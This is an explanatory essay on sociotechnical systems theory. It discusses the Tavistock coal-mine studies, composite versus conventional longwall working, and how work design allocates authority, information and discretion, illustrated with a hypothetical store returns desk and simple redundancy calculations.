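# Sociotechnical systems theory: how work design allocates authority, information and discretion

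## What is sociotechnical systems theory?

Sociotechnical systems theory is a theory of how organisations arrange work. Its central claim is that what people can do at work depends more on how their employer divides and controls the work than on the values the employer announces. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London developed it from 1949 onwards, starting in British coal mines. The best known of them were Eric Trist, Fred Emery and Ken Bamforth, who had been a miner. Their term "sociotechnical" joins the people who do the work with the equipment they use, which engineers and personnel managers usually handled separately.

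According to Enid Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design*, a group of therapists, researchers and consultants, most of them from the Tavistock Clinic, founded the institute in 1946 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. They had treated soldiers damaged by the war, often in groups, and thought the same techniques could help industry, where they saw many people spending their days on simple, routine tasks. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) adds a military source, his work with the War Office Selection Boards, which chose officers partly by putting candidates into groups without an appointed leader and letting leadership emerge. That experience, together with the psychologist Kurt Lewin's experiments on group decisions, persuaded him that small groups could regulate themselves and that industry was wasting this capacity. According to STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving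 Heritage of STSD*, the approach began in psychoanalysis, and systems thinking came slightly later, when Emery and others added ideas from physics and biology.

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute began two industrial projects, one at the Glacier Metal Company and one in the coal industry. Trist and Bamforth published their paper on coal mining in 1951, and Emery set out a general model of social and technical systems in 1959. Norwegian employers and unions brought Tavistock researchers into a national programme of industrial democracy in 1962. A book on the mining studies followed in 1963, and Shell's British company took up the approach in 1965. By 1973, according to Trist, Sweden alone had between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects of various sizes. Interest later declined. In Mumford's account, companies in the 1980s wanted lower costs and saw sociotechnical projects as expensive and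 risky, and in the 1990s most of those that wanted change chose lean production or business process re-engineering instead.

### Work systems and their two sides

A work system is a set of activities that forms a functioning whole, together with the people and equipment that carry it out. At a department store's returns desk, for example, clerks and a supervisor use a till, a sales database and a refund policy to turn customers' complaints into refunds, exchanges or refusals. Trist made the work system, rather than the single job, the basic object of study, because nobody can tell whether a clerk's job is well designed without knowing what the supervisor keeps for herself and what the clerk can do on the till. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues applied the idea to coal mining by treating each production unit in a group of Durham pits as a sociotechnical system.

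Emery's 1959 model specified what made up the technical and social sides of a system. On the technical side, he listed eight dimensions, including the natural characteristics of the material, the level of mechanisation, the spread of the process over space and time, and the physical setting. On the social side, he listed occupational roles, methods of payment, the relation between supervisor and supervised, and the culture of the work. He deliberately left out personal feelings and friendships. He thought they mattered, but he did not start from them because, in Trist's summary, an organisation has to create a suitable structure before good relations can develop.

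The boundary between the social and technical systems varies between authors. Trist puts people in the social system and equipment in the technical system. Mumford counts the work structure that comes with a technology as part of the technical system, and limits the social system to teams, coordination, control and delegated responsibility. So a rule that each clerk handles only one type of product could belong to either system. For most purposes the difference does not matter, as long as somebody examines the rule.

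Not every organisation is primarily sociotechnical. Emery reserved the term for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output, and excluded those whose main business is to instil values or represent interests. Some organisations are mixed, such as Trist's example of a prison with both an electronic surveillance system and a therapeutic community. The aims of the two may well conflict.

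Trist and Emery also called the work system an open system, a term they took from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. An open system, such as a living cell, keeps itself in a steady state while exchanging material with its surroundings. A factory takes in materials, labour and orders, sends out goods, and has to keep functioning when any of these changes. Emery used the idea to argue that people and equipment together form the open system, so an analysis has to cover both. An enterprise survives by converting inputs into outputs. The equipment does much of the converting, so it affects which disturbances reach the workers and how far they can correct them. Researchers who study only the social system therefore cannot state the conditions under which the enterprise holds steady.

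### Authority, information and discretion

The things a work design grants or withholds can be grouped as authority, information and discretion. *Authority* is the recognised right to make or change a decision and to commit the resources it needs. *Information* is what a person needs to know about the state of the work in time to act on it. *Discretion* is the part of a job in which the worker chooses what to do instead of following a rule or a superior's instructions. The idea of discretion comes from Elliott Jaques, the Tavistock researcher who led the Glacier project. He divided every job into a prescribed part and a discretionary part.

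A person at the returns desk can easily have authority, information or discretion without having the other two. In ordinary speech people don't separate them, since a person "in charge" is supposed to have all three.

Suppose a clerk can pay refunds from the till and nobody reviews her decisions. Company policy tells her to refund every item that comes with a receipt less than thirty days old and to refuse all others. She has authority, because her decisions commit the shop's money, but no discretion, because the policy leaves her no choice. Without access to the sales records, she also lacks the information to notice that a customer has already used the same receipt at another branch.

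A clerk who has the records but no authority or discretion can see that forty people have returned the same kettle this month, and that the customer in front of her is telling the truth about the faulty switch. She can't act on this, because the till won't open without the supervisor's code and she has been told to send every dispute upstairs without comment.

In another arrangement, the supervisor asks the clerk to recommend whatever outcome she thinks is fair. No policy limits her recommendation, so she has discretion over it. She still cannot see the records, and the supervisor alone decides. Her influence over the refund therefore depends entirely on whether the supervisor takes her advice, even though her job might look like the most trusted of the three.

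Mumford found the same gap between authority and information in whole groups. She called groups "semi-autonomous" if they have the authority to decide but may lack the means, such as an adequate information system, and "self-managing" if they have both authority and the necessary knowledge. Other writers use the two labels interchangeably for any autonomous work group, meaning one that allocates and regulates its own tasks within agreed limits. Her distinction is useful because a manager can announce a transfer of authority in an afternoon, while providing the information may require a new reporting system.

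### Scientific management and human relations

The Tavistock researchers argued against two established ways of running a workplace, scientific management and bureaucracy. Practitioners of scientific management, the programme of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, studied and timed the work, split it into single tasks, prescribed how each worker should do his, and left coordination to supervisors. Trist thought that by the middle of the twentieth century managers had combined this programme with bureaucracy as the sociologist Max Weber had described it, and he called the result "technocratic bureaucracy". In that model engineers chose the machinery, then designed whatever organisation it seemed to require. Everyone involved accepted this sequence, and nobody counted what Trist calls the "people cost".

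He had seen the process in the Dundee jute industry in the late 1930s, while on a team studying unemployment. Employers were "rationalising" the spinning section. Some workers lost their jobs, and those who stayed lost much of their skill and came under closer managerial control. Workers with jobs told the interviewers that they might as well be unemployed.

The human relations movement, which developed between the wars and is usually associated with Elton Mayo, was a response to discontent of this kind. Its followers tried to improve attitudes, communication and supervisors' manner, but Trist objects that they left the jobs unchanged. In his account, employers first let technology determine the work, then tried to make up for the damage with better conditions of employment, and later with better relations. His main example is Glacier Metal, where management adopted progressive personnel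 policies and profoundly changed its dealings with labour. Jaques still found an undiminished "split at the bottom of the executive chain" there because, Trist argues, nothing had altered the structure of jobs or the immediate experience of doing them.

Glacier is a single company, though, and Mumford reads it differently. She reports that the new forms of consultation worked, within limits that authoritarian senior managers set. Jaques, she says, eventually left the Tavistock because he had come to believe that the authority structure of British industry, backed by law, made real employee democracy difficult if not impossible. In her account, the obstacle lay at the top of the firm as much as in the design of shop-floor jobs. Trist was also describing a rival movement, and he gives human relations little credit, whereas Mumford associates it with American industry becoming more democratic.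 His criticism is still useful in a narrower form, because friendlier treatment does not by itself let workers make decisions they could not make before.

### Joint optimisation and organisational choice

Sociotechnical systems theory holds that the social and technical sides of work should be designed together, because engineers who consider only the machinery go wrong, as do personnel managers who consider only attitudes. Trist first described the aim as a good match between people and equipment, on which both economic performance and job satisfaction depend. During the Norwegian programme, Emery restated it as *joint optimisation*, which meant designing both sides together because optimising either alone makes the whole perform worse. As Trist reports it, Emery argued that equipment follows the laws of the natural sciences, whereas people have purposes. Yet neither can turn inputs into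 outputs without the other, so the best arrangement for one depends on what the other is like.

Some invented figures for the returns desk make the logic plain. They give the number of cases that the desk settles in an hour.

| | Clerks pass hard cases to the supervisor | Clerks settle all cases themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Fast till, no sales records | 20 | 16 |
| Slower till, full sales records | 17 | 25 |

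The store starts at 20. An engineer tries the slower till without changing the clerks' job, and the figure drops to 17, so he or she puts the fast till back. A personnel manager keeps the fast till and lets clerks settle everything. The figure drops to 16 because the clerks are now guessing, but the manager concludes that they cannot handle the responsibility. Each has fairly tested one half of the design, but neither has found that making both changes together raises the figure to 25.

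The example also shows that joint *design* matters only where the best technical arrangement depends on the social one, a condition the slogan omits. If output is *P*(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the social arrangement and *t* the technical one, the best combination can never be worse than the best choice of *t* with *s* held fixed, but this is true of any two things a manager can vary. If the slower till had been better in both columns, the engineers could have chosen it first, the managers could have settled the clerks' job afterwards, and the store would have lost nothing. Emery and Trist assert that the two sides of a work system do interact, which is plausible but has to be checked case by case.

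Mumford gives joint optimisation a more ethical meaning. For her it is a reminder to consider human needs when new technology arrives, and to give the social and the technical equal weight whenever possible. She acknowledges that people have interpreted the phrase in many ways. Emery's version is a prediction about performance, so a disappointing trial would count against it, whereas someone could remain committed to giving human needs equal weight however many trials disappointed.

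Joint optimisation presupposes *organisational choice*, the idea that one technology permits several forms of social organisation. Trist drew this idea from the coalfields, where he found miners working with similar equipment under very different arrangements, and he used it to challenge the belief that machinery determines how people must work. Open systems theory has a matching concept, equifinality, which means that a system can reach the same end state from different starting points and by different routes. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-technical theory*, list equifinality among the ideas that sociotechnical theory inherited from von Bertalanffy.

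Technology limits organisational choice. Emery himself gave it a major part in determining how an enterprise can regulate itself, and a till with no sales records does rule out some arrangements. This is compatible with organisational choice if technology narrows the range of workable organisations but leaves more than one. Organisational choice is also easy to overrate. Two workplaces with the same machines and different organisations are enough to show that a choice exists, but not that the alternative is better or that a third workplace could copy it.

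### Two readings of the central claim

The claim that work design matters more than stated values can mean two things, and writers in this tradition slide between them.

On the weak reading, work design limits what people *can* do, whatever values the organisation announces. A store may promise to put customers first, but if the till stays locked and the returns policy doesn't change, the clerk cannot refund a faulty kettle, however sincerely she and her employer believe in that promise.

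On the strong reading, design also determines what people *will* do. If the clerk can open the till, see the records and act without the policy, she will treat customers well. This is a much larger claim. She might instead refund her friends, refuse everybody to keep the queue short, or keep sending hard cases upstairs because the last clerk who used her own judgement got into trouble.

Emery's view that structure has to come before good relations requires only the weak reading, since it makes structure a precondition and not a guarantee. Trist's general account also allows for influence in the other direction, because he writes that people's values and expectations about work change over time and that these changes alter what designers have to work with. But the more hopeful passages in the literature, in which redesigned jobs bring commitment and cooperation, rely on the strong reading.

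Both readings have to be tested against the evidence, from the coal mines onwards. Workplaces where people regularly did what the design should have prevented would count against the weak reading, as would workplaces where a change of declared values alone gave people new powers to act. The strong reading is harder to establish because it requires the same design to produce much the same conduct under different managers, pay systems and workforces, which one successful group cannot show.

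## What did the coal-mine studies find?

Before mechanisation, miners in British pits dug coal by hand in small groups, each doing the whole job on its own short stretch of the seam. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, Talking About Organizations' summary of Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper, the men worked close together and formed strong bonds. They needed little supervision because no part of the job belonged to anyone outside the group. If a man set a roof prop badly, he or his partner would soon be working under it.

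With coal-cutting machines and conveyor belts, men could work along a much longer face, or exposed wall of coal. Managers called the new method "longwall" mining. In the Durham pits that the Tavistock researchers studied later, one production unit, or panel, had an eighty-yard face on each side of a central tunnel. About forty men worked the panel in three shifts, which together made up a cycle. A cycle normally took 24 hours and moved each face forward five or six feet.

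*Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from two chapters of their 1963 book *Organizational Choice*, describes the steps in mining the coal. Cuttermen ran an electric machine along the face to cut a slot under the coal. Scufflers cleared out the slot, a driller bored holes for explosives, and the blast brought the coal down. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the loose coal on to a conveyor and propped up the roof as they cleared the space beneath it, while hewers with pneumatic picks took out the coal at the head of the central tunnel. Pullers then moved the conveyor and the heavy steel roof supports forward to the new face, while stonemen enlarged and extended the tunnels. The cuttermen could then start again.

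Each group therefore started with the conditions the previous group had left. The pullers could not start until the face was clear of coal, and the cuttermen had to wait for the pullers. The pit also raised coal only at set times, so fillers who fell behind could not keep working until they finished. A breakdown in the morning could still be delaying the cycle that night, after the men who saw it had gone home.

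### Isolated dependence

Trist and Bamforth's paper is about how this cycle affected the men, especially the fillers. Filling needed more miners than any other step. The Lean Thinker's *What is a "Socio-Technical System?"* (2022) describes a version of the cycle in which filling also came last. One team took the conveyor apart, a night crew of eight extended the tunnels at either end of the face, and another team rebuilt the conveyor in its new position. The shots were then fired, and the day shift came in to load the coal. The fillers had to deal with any faults in the earlier work.

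The Tavistock researchers called the fillers' position "isolated dependence", and a chapter on the filling shift in the institute's collected papers is titled *The Stress of Isolated Dependence*. A filler depended on men whom he did not work beside and could not instruct. He found out how well they had done their jobs when he arrived at the face, too late to ask them to do anything differently. Isolation or dependence alone is fairly ordinary. A hand-got miner depended on his partner but could see what the partner was doing and argue with him about it, and someone who works alone on a self-contained task is isolated but isn't waiting for anyone.

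The paper's subtitle refers to the "defences" of a work group, a psychoanalytic term for the ways people protect themselves from distress. Talking About Organizations reports low morale, internal fighting, blaming and growing resistance among the miners. Blaming another shift must have been especially easy, since its members were not there to reply. Miners also escaped by staying at home. Trist recalls that absenteeism averaged 20% among the men who remained in the industry, while many others were leaving for factory jobs. In their later work, the Tavistock researchers treated part of such absence as a withdrawal from strain.

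The facts can be explained without psychoanalysis. Miners might blame other shifts because those shifts left them extra work, and they might stay away because the work was exhausting and they could get factory jobs. Because the 1951 paper is a detailed description of a way of working, it cannot separate the effects of the longwall cycle from those of everything else that made mining unattractive after the war. Its more lasting contribution is the observation that the cycle made the men's tasks highly dependent on one another while keeping the men apart. Someone else then had to coordinate the work. Managers could no longer see the whole operation, so mines added layers of supervision, which Trist says became coercive.

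Trist and Bamforth wrote that the hand-got groups had *responsible autonomy*, meaning that a group regulates its own work on a whole task and answers for the result. Autonomy alone would not have been enough. A cutting team on a longwall also had some freedom, and could use it to cut carelessly, but it answered only for the number of yards it cut.

### The Haighmoor seam

The research began with an exception to this pattern. Bamforth, by then a fellow of the institute, revisited the South Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked and reported a different arrangement in a new seam, the Haighmoor. The Durham studies came later, although Psych Safety's summary of the 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, places its fieldwork there. The National Coal Board had previously asked the institute to compare a good mine with a bad one, but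 according to Trist, his team was not welcome underground under the Board's auspices. At the Haighmoor, Bamforth could introduce him, and the local management and the union agreed to the research.

Trist found groups of men who swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with very little supervision. He reported high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents, in contrast to the conventional coalfaces in the same pit. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme and the men, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it, without researchers designing either part. The men told Trist that they had drawn on practices from before mechanisation.

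The Haighmoor case does not prove organisational choice, though Trist took it as proof. He gives no figures in his retrospective account. More seriously, the new seam differed in its technology as well as its organisation. Better roof control had made it possible to mine the Haighmoor by "shortwall", so the self-managing groups worked shorter faces than the conventional ones. A sceptic could say that the shorter face had made the small group possible again, which is the kind of technological explanation Trist wanted to refute. To rule it out, he needed to compare longwalls that had the same equipment but were organised differently.

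### Two longwalls in Durham

He and his colleagues found them in the 1950s in north-west Durham, where some miners had developed what the researchers called *composite working*. On a composite longwall, one group of multiskilled men ran the whole cycle, rotated its members through the tasks and shifts, and equally divided a single pay note, the account on which management paid a group. On a conventional longwall, each group had one task and its own note. McLennan's short description of the same comparison adds that management coordinated the work on the conventional face, while the men did most of the coordinating on the composite face.

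Trist and colleagues chose one face of each type. Both were in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, and had the same cutting technology, similar haulage and the same set of roles. Neither was set up as an experiment. They were the two most extreme forms of organisation the team found, so the differences below are probably larger than a manager could have expected between average faces of each type.

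| | Conventional longwall | Composite longwall |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the full cycle | 38 | 41 |
| Separate pay notes | 14 | 1 |
| Face time on work that did not advance the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the face lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Items involved in settling pay | 170 | 7 |

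The third row accounts for much of the rest. On the conventional face, nearly a third of the men's time went on waiting, overtime, and jobs other than their own. Trist and colleagues attribute only 7 percentage points of this to unavoidable causes and the other 25 to work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they had no reason to avoid leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and did not worry much about how their props would affect the pullers. The pullers left old supports in the path of the cutting machine. On average the fillers also left 11% of the coal on the face, and the pullers had to load it before they could begin. The pullers spent 62% of their time on such extra work, compared with 8% for the stonemen, whose job depended little on anyone else's.

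The men had no reason to stop this, because management paid for the extra work. Trist and colleagues call the arrangement an "institution of made work". The fourteen groups were competing for the same budget, and open competition would have damaged the solidarity they needed when they faced management. If each group tolerated the mess it inherited, charged for clearing it and left some of its own, everyone could earn more without a quarrel. The researchers thought this collusion was largely unwitting. I think the piece rates are enough to explain it, without supposing that the miners were unusually selfish or badly led.

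The men on the composite face shared one pay note. An agreed fixed payment covered minor and extra tasks, and output determined another 42% of what they could earn. A man who left extra work for the next shift therefore gained nothing, and because the men rotated, he might well be on that shift himself before long. They left the face clear and the timber in line.

The two faces also differed in what the men could do once something had gone wrong. A conventional group that finished early could not start the next task, because that task belonged to another group. No conventional cycle was ahead of schedule at the end of the filling shift, compared with 22% of composite cycles. When the conventional face fell behind, only management could respond, and it had to send in extra men equal to 6% of the team in an average week. The composite team carried on with whatever task came next, a practice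 that Trist and colleagues call task continuity, and it never needed reinforcements. This is good evidence for the weak reading of the theory's central claim, that work design limits what people can do, because the division of tasks prevented the men on a conventional face from getting ahead however keen they were.

The difference in absence is harder to interpret. Absence without any stated reason was 4.3% on the conventional face and 0.4% on the composite one, and the rates for sickness and for accidents were each about twice as high on the conventional face. Trist and colleagues attribute the lower absence on the composite face to relief from strain. When the roof was bad, the same pullers had to cope with it day after day on the conventional face, while the composite men could take turns. In their second comparison, however, absence among face workers averaged 12% across the whole composite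 pit, already far below the 20% on the neighbouring conventional panel. Some of the gap may have been a difference between the two pits rather than between the two ways of working.

### How much more coal?

The composite face produced 5.3 tons per man per shift and the conventional face 3.5, but the raw figures are not a fair comparison. The composite team had thicker coal (26 inches against 21) but also more stone to remove (6 inches of "band" in the seam against 1.5). The conventional face was interrupted more often by problems with its haulage, the system that carried the coal away. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency and expressed its actual output as a share of that.

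| Measure | Conventional | Composite | Composite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 | 51% |
| Share of potential, no allowance for haulage | 67% | 95% | 42% |
| Share of potential, full allowance for haulage | 78% | 95% | 22% |

The last column, calculated by division, shows that the adjustments more than halve the advantage. The estimates of potential were 5.6 tons for the composite face and 4.5 for the conventional one. The 4.5 figure must already include the haulage allowance, since 3.5 is 78% of 4.5. Without the allowance, a score of 67% implies a potential of about 5.2 tons.

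Whether to make the allowance depends on why the haulage was poor. If the conventional team just had bad luck with its equipment, 78% is the fair figure. But the haulage was poor partly because managers kept taking maintenance men away to help faces that had fallen behind, so the allowance would partly correct for a problem that the conventional system caused. The seam had also outgrown its original haulage, which was not obviously the fault of the work organisation. The fair figure is presumably between the adjusted and unadjusted ones.

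Trist later summarised the advantage as 25% higher output. However he arrived at that number, it is close to the 22% that remains after the full allowance, so it is at the cautious end of the range. This is still a large gain for a change that required no new machinery, but it is the result for one pair of faces, after an adjustment that the researchers estimated themselves.

### The deputies' work

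The deputy was the first-line supervisor underground. By law he had to patrol his district, test for gas and enforce the rules on roof supports. Trist and colleagues found that on the conventional face he spent almost all his remaining time dealing with breakdowns, shortages of coal tubs, and pay. He argued with each group about what work needed doing and then bargained over what it was worth, which involved the 170 pay items. This left him little time to prevent breakdowns.

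The same thing happened further up the hierarchy. The overman, who ran a shift across six to eight faces, sent men and tubs to whichever faces could still get coal out that day. The night shift was meant for maintenance and development but was used to clear up the day's failures, and the neglected maintenance then caused more failures. The undermanager, the lowest official responsible for the whole cycle, was three ranks away from the coal face. He had given up on raising productivity and concentrated on costs. He believed his problem was that the task groups were strong enough to push up prices.

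None of the managers saw anything wrong with the face, which they had recommended to the researchers as a normal, well-established longwall. When they saw the results, they at first dismissed them as a special case. They said that several faces were close to the boundary of the workings, so there had been little point in investing in them, and that the new faces would be better. When the researchers visited the new faces some months later, they found fewer interruptions from outside, but the fillers were still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often.

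On the composite face the deputy no longer had to drive the men or haggle with them. He spent more time on safety and on making sure the team would have what it needed, so his work moved from inside the group to its boundary. A number of deputies felt that their jobs had vanished, though all but the most rigid adapted. One of the three overmen was no longer needed, and the colliery manager remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." The night shift went back to maintenance.

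Trist and colleagues conclude that the group had taken over the management of its own task, and so had closed the split between managers and managed that Jaques had found at Glacier Metal. The claim seems reasonable for this pit, but the change was not automatic. Management and the union negotiated for a year, and the talks might have collapsed without support from higher management. The researchers also mention another panel, under the same colliery manager, where the group failed to become self-regulating and he had to involve himself closely. Giving a group responsibility for the cycle evidently did not guarantee that it would take control of it, which is a problem for the strong reading.

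### One face of each kind

Trist and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only one conventional face with one composite face, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. They therefore claimed to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. They defended the small sample by saying they had aimed at something like a crucial experiment, in which a close match between the conditions matters more than the number of cases.

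That defence depends on how well the groups were matched, and they were matched well on machinery but poorly on people and pay. The composite men had chosen their own workmates, so they could have left out anyone who was often ill, quarrelsome or slow. A team chosen that way would have less absence and fewer lost cuts under almost any organisation. The men were also unusually well qualified. All of them could fill, drill, pull and do stonework, and between half and two thirds could also cut.

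Pay is the more serious difficulty, because it changed together with the organisation. If management had kept the conventional men in their separate tasks but put all 38 on one shared pay note, the cuttermen would have had a reason to cut cleanly, and much of the made work might have disappeared. They would still have been unable to start the next task when they finished early. The shared pay note may therefore account for much of the tidiness, and task continuity for the ability to catch up, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed because both changed at once.

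Even so, the study is better than a comparison of two output figures, because the researchers traced the lost time to particular groups and reasons. The pullers lost the most time, much of it because of coal that the fillers had left. The stonemen, who depended on hardly anyone, lost the least. The theory predicts this pattern, which general laziness or bad management would not obviously produce. I would give the pattern more weight than the 22%.

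### Two composite panels

The second comparison deals with some of these objections, because both of its panels were composite. They lay side by side in the same pit, with the same technology, haulage, seam conditions and pay agreement. Both teams had selected themselves and practised task continuity. No. 2 Panel was the composite face from the first comparison, so the two comparisons involve only three panels.

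The teams had organised themselves differently within the same agreement. On No. 1 Panel the men divided into two teams, one for each face, and a man usually kept to one main task and one place. On No. 2 Panel a single team worked both faces. Its two main shift groups swapped every fortnight between filling and the work of pulling and stonework, and no job belonged to any one man. Trist and colleagues regarded No. 1 Panel as composite working with some conventional features, and they expected it to do slightly worse.

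The difference in output was slight. Over twenty months the two panels together lost only 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles. No. 2 Panel consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. The efficiency gap in the first comparison was at least 17 points. The two measures are not identical, but if they are roughly comparable, rotation explains little of the original gap. Most of it would have to come from features that both composite panels had and the conventional one lacked, such as the shared pay note, task continuity and self-selection.

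Rotation mattered more for the men than for coal output, as became clear when conditions deteriorated. In about the last five months, the coal grew thinner and the stone, which is almost twice as heavy, grew thicker. Management ordered a deeper cut to keep up production. Each filler now had to handle 17.5 tons per shift in less time at the face. His bonus depended only on the volume of coal, so he earned nothing extra for handling the stone.

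On No. 1 Panel, single days off doubled. The increase was mainly in one-day sickness and minor accidents, while absence without a reason hardly changed. No. 2 Panel had rougher conditions but no increase beyond what chance could explain. Because each panel is compared with its own baseline, a lasting difference between the teams, such as one having healthier members, cannot easily account for the result. The No. 1 men may have been less able to bear a heavier load, but the researchers had found no difference between the teams in qualifications or experience.

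Their explanation is that No. 2 Panel could spread the load in two ways. One was to share it among its men, which was possible because they moved between work groups more than twice as often as the men on No. 1. As conditions got worse, they moved less, and they kept substitutes and less fit men away from cutting, pulling and bad roof. Because enough of the men had the experience for these jobs, nobody had to do the worst ones for long.

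The men on No. 2 Panel could also spread the work of clearing a delay over two or three shifts. They had worked all the shifts themselves, knew what each could reasonably manage, and did not think worse of their workmates for leaving something undone. When a shift on No. 1 Panel inherited a delay, the men tried to clear all of it before they went home, on top of their own work, because they did not want to pass it on. They were, if anything, more conscientious than the No. 2 men, but this wore them out and did not make up for the way the job was arranged.

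Trist and colleagues say the results show "unequivocally" that the conventional features held No. 1 Panel back. That word is too strong for evidence from two teams and one bad spell. The teams were also not fully independent. In another chapter of the 1963 study, Trist, Higgin and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 men on the west face of No. 1 Panel had previously worked as substitutes on No. 2, and that this face had a planned system of task and shift rotation from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the description of No. 1 as a panel whose men kept to one job. The researchers concede that features of each panel appeared on the other, increasingly over time. This overlap would normally make the measured differences smaller, so it does not explain the rise in absence, but it makes it harder to tell which feature of No. 1 Panel was responsible.

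In their general conclusion, they recommend composite working where a task consists of interdependent activities and the members of the group can take over one another's part. Later summaries tend to omit these conditions. Coal-getting met both once the men had learned several jobs. Work in a hospital operating theatre is at least as interdependent, but the surgeon and the anaesthetist cannot swap jobs.

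## How does a work design distribute authority, information and discretion?

Jaques divided the content of jobs into prescribed and discretionary. The prescribed content is everything the employer has settled beforehand, whether in a rule, a target or the construction of the equipment. At a shop's returns desk, it includes the thirty-day limit on refunds and the order in which the clerk must enter details into the till, although nobody wrote that order down as a rule. If the shop leaves the clerk to decide whether a scratch counts as damage, that decision is part of the discretionary content.

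Every job combines rules and discretion. A clerk under the strictest policy still has to judge whether a torn piece of paper is a receipt, and even the most trusted clerk works within limits that someone else has set. Changing a job therefore changes how much is left to the worker's discretion, often without the designer meaning it to. For example, a new till menu that lists only four reasons for a return reduces the clerk's discretion, though the programmer may see it as tidying the data.

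One of the principles Trist saw in practice at the Haighmoor seam was a preference for the discretionary part of work. In a 1985 review that Mumford summarises, William Pasmore specified that members of a work group should have as many discretionary tasks as prescribed ones. But counting tasks is a poor way to measure discretion, because it matters more whether workers can decide what to do when something goes wrong. A clerk might choose how to greet customers, stack the forms and arrange the counter, and still have no say over refunds.

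Rules can also increase a worker's discretion. *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler, 1996) argues that research on written rules and procedures produced conflicting results because researchers measured how many rules there were and paid too little attention to what kind. Organisations design some rules to help employees master their tasks. For example, a fault-finding guide for kettles is a set of instructions that lets a clerk settle cases she would otherwise have sent to the supervisor.

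### Redundancy of parts and redundancy of functions

Every organisation needs spare capacity, because people fall ill and machines break down. Emery described two ways of providing it. Under *redundancy of parts*, the designer makes each part as simple and cheap as possible and keeps spares. In Trist's account, the typical part is an unskilled worker in a narrow job, who needs little training and costs little to replace. Under *redundancy of functions*, each part can do several things, so the same people can reorganise when circumstances change.

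A calculation for a hypothetical workshop illustrates the difference. The workshop has five tasks, and each needs one person for the whole day. Each worker turns up with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

| Staff | Condition for a full day's work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, one per task | All five turn up: 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| Ten specialists, two per task | At least one of each pair turns up: (1 − 0.1²)⁵ | 95% |
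| Seven people who can each do every task | At least five of the seven turn up | 97% |

The ten specialists fail whenever both people for the same task are away, even if the other eight are present and four of them have nothing to do. The seven all-rounders fail only when three or more are away, and they do slightly better than the specialists despite having three fewer people.

Versatility alone would not have achieved this. Five all-rounders, like five specialists, can cover every task only 59% of the time, because when one is absent the other four cannot do five full-time tasks. The all-rounders' only advantage is that they can choose which task to postpone, whereas among specialists the absent person's task goes undone.

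The calculation also leaves out most of the drawbacks of using all-rounders. Seven all-rounders must learn 35 skills between them, while ten specialists need only ten. Someone who does a task one day in five may do it more slowly or less well than someone who does nothing else, and in some trades that would be unacceptable. Absences are also not independent, because a flu outbreak can remove half a team at once, and then neither kind of redundancy helps much.

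Five specialists and two all-rounders also reach 97%, the same as seven all-rounders, because any five of the group's seven members can cover the work between them. This mixed group needs only 15 skills in total. Real groups seem to settle on a similar partial overlap. Trist reports that most autonomous groups tolerate a wide range of preferences about learning several jobs. He also mentions "matrix" groups, described by P. G. Herbst, whose members' skills overlap only in part because the work is too complex for everyone to learn all of it. The argument for redundancy of functions strongly supports some overlap in skills, but it gives much weaker support for everyone learning everything.

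### Two places to put coordination

Emery built two principles of organisational design on this distinction. Under the first, each worker has a task, and a supervisor one level above coordinates the tasks. Under the second, the members of a work group divide and coordinate the tasks among themselves and answer jointly for the result.

Redundancy matters in practice because people who know one another's jobs can fill a gap without asking anyone. A specialist cannot cover for a missing colleague in another trade, so somebody who can see all the positions has to find a spare and send him. Hugh Murray saw this in the late 1960s in British mines with very advanced equipment. According to Trist, managers there used a "pit market" to post men to vacancies in their speciality all over the mine. The combination of specialised roles and high absence caused widespread disruption to production, and the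 work teams had little cohesion.

Trist generalises the point with an idea from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. He argues that in many situations a group can correct more of what goes wrong than the same individuals can when each has a separate link to an outside supervisor. Five workers who report separately to a supervisor have five channels, and every adjustment between two of them has to go through the supervisor. If they deal with each other directly, ten pairs can make adjustments on the spot, and the supervisor's attention no longer limits how many problems they can handle at once.

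Emery pairs broad skills with self-regulation, but either can exist without the other. A manager can hire seven all-rounders and tell each of them every morning which task to do, which gives the employer flexibility without giving the workers any control. Conversely, a surgeon and an anaesthetist cannot swap jobs, but they still adjust to each other throughout an operation. Broad skills make it easier for a group to regulate itself, but somebody still has to grant it the authority to do so.

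### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, gave a more general reason why narrow jobs are hard to run. Under his *law of requisite variety*, a regulator can hold a result steady only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it meets. "Variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose there are *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* possible responses, and no response produces the same result for two different disturbances. Then there are at least *D*/*R* different results.

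A returns clerk who faces twelve kinds of problem but has only three responses must use at least one response for four or more kinds. If the same response gives a different result for each kind of problem, customers end up with at least four different results, when the store wanted only one, a fair settlement. With twelve responses, the clerk could in principle reach a fair settlement every time. But if a refund settles six of the problems equally well, those six count as one, and a few responses may be enough.

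Missing information limits the clerk in the same way, because she has to treat problems alike if she cannot tell them apart, whatever her powers. If she can distinguish only *k* kinds of case, the smallest possible number of results is *D* divided by the smaller of *R* and *k*. With the same twelve problems and six permitted responses, but records that let her distinguish only three kinds of case, at least four different results remain. Another six permitted responses would not change that, but records that let her distinguish six kinds of case would reduce the minimum to two.

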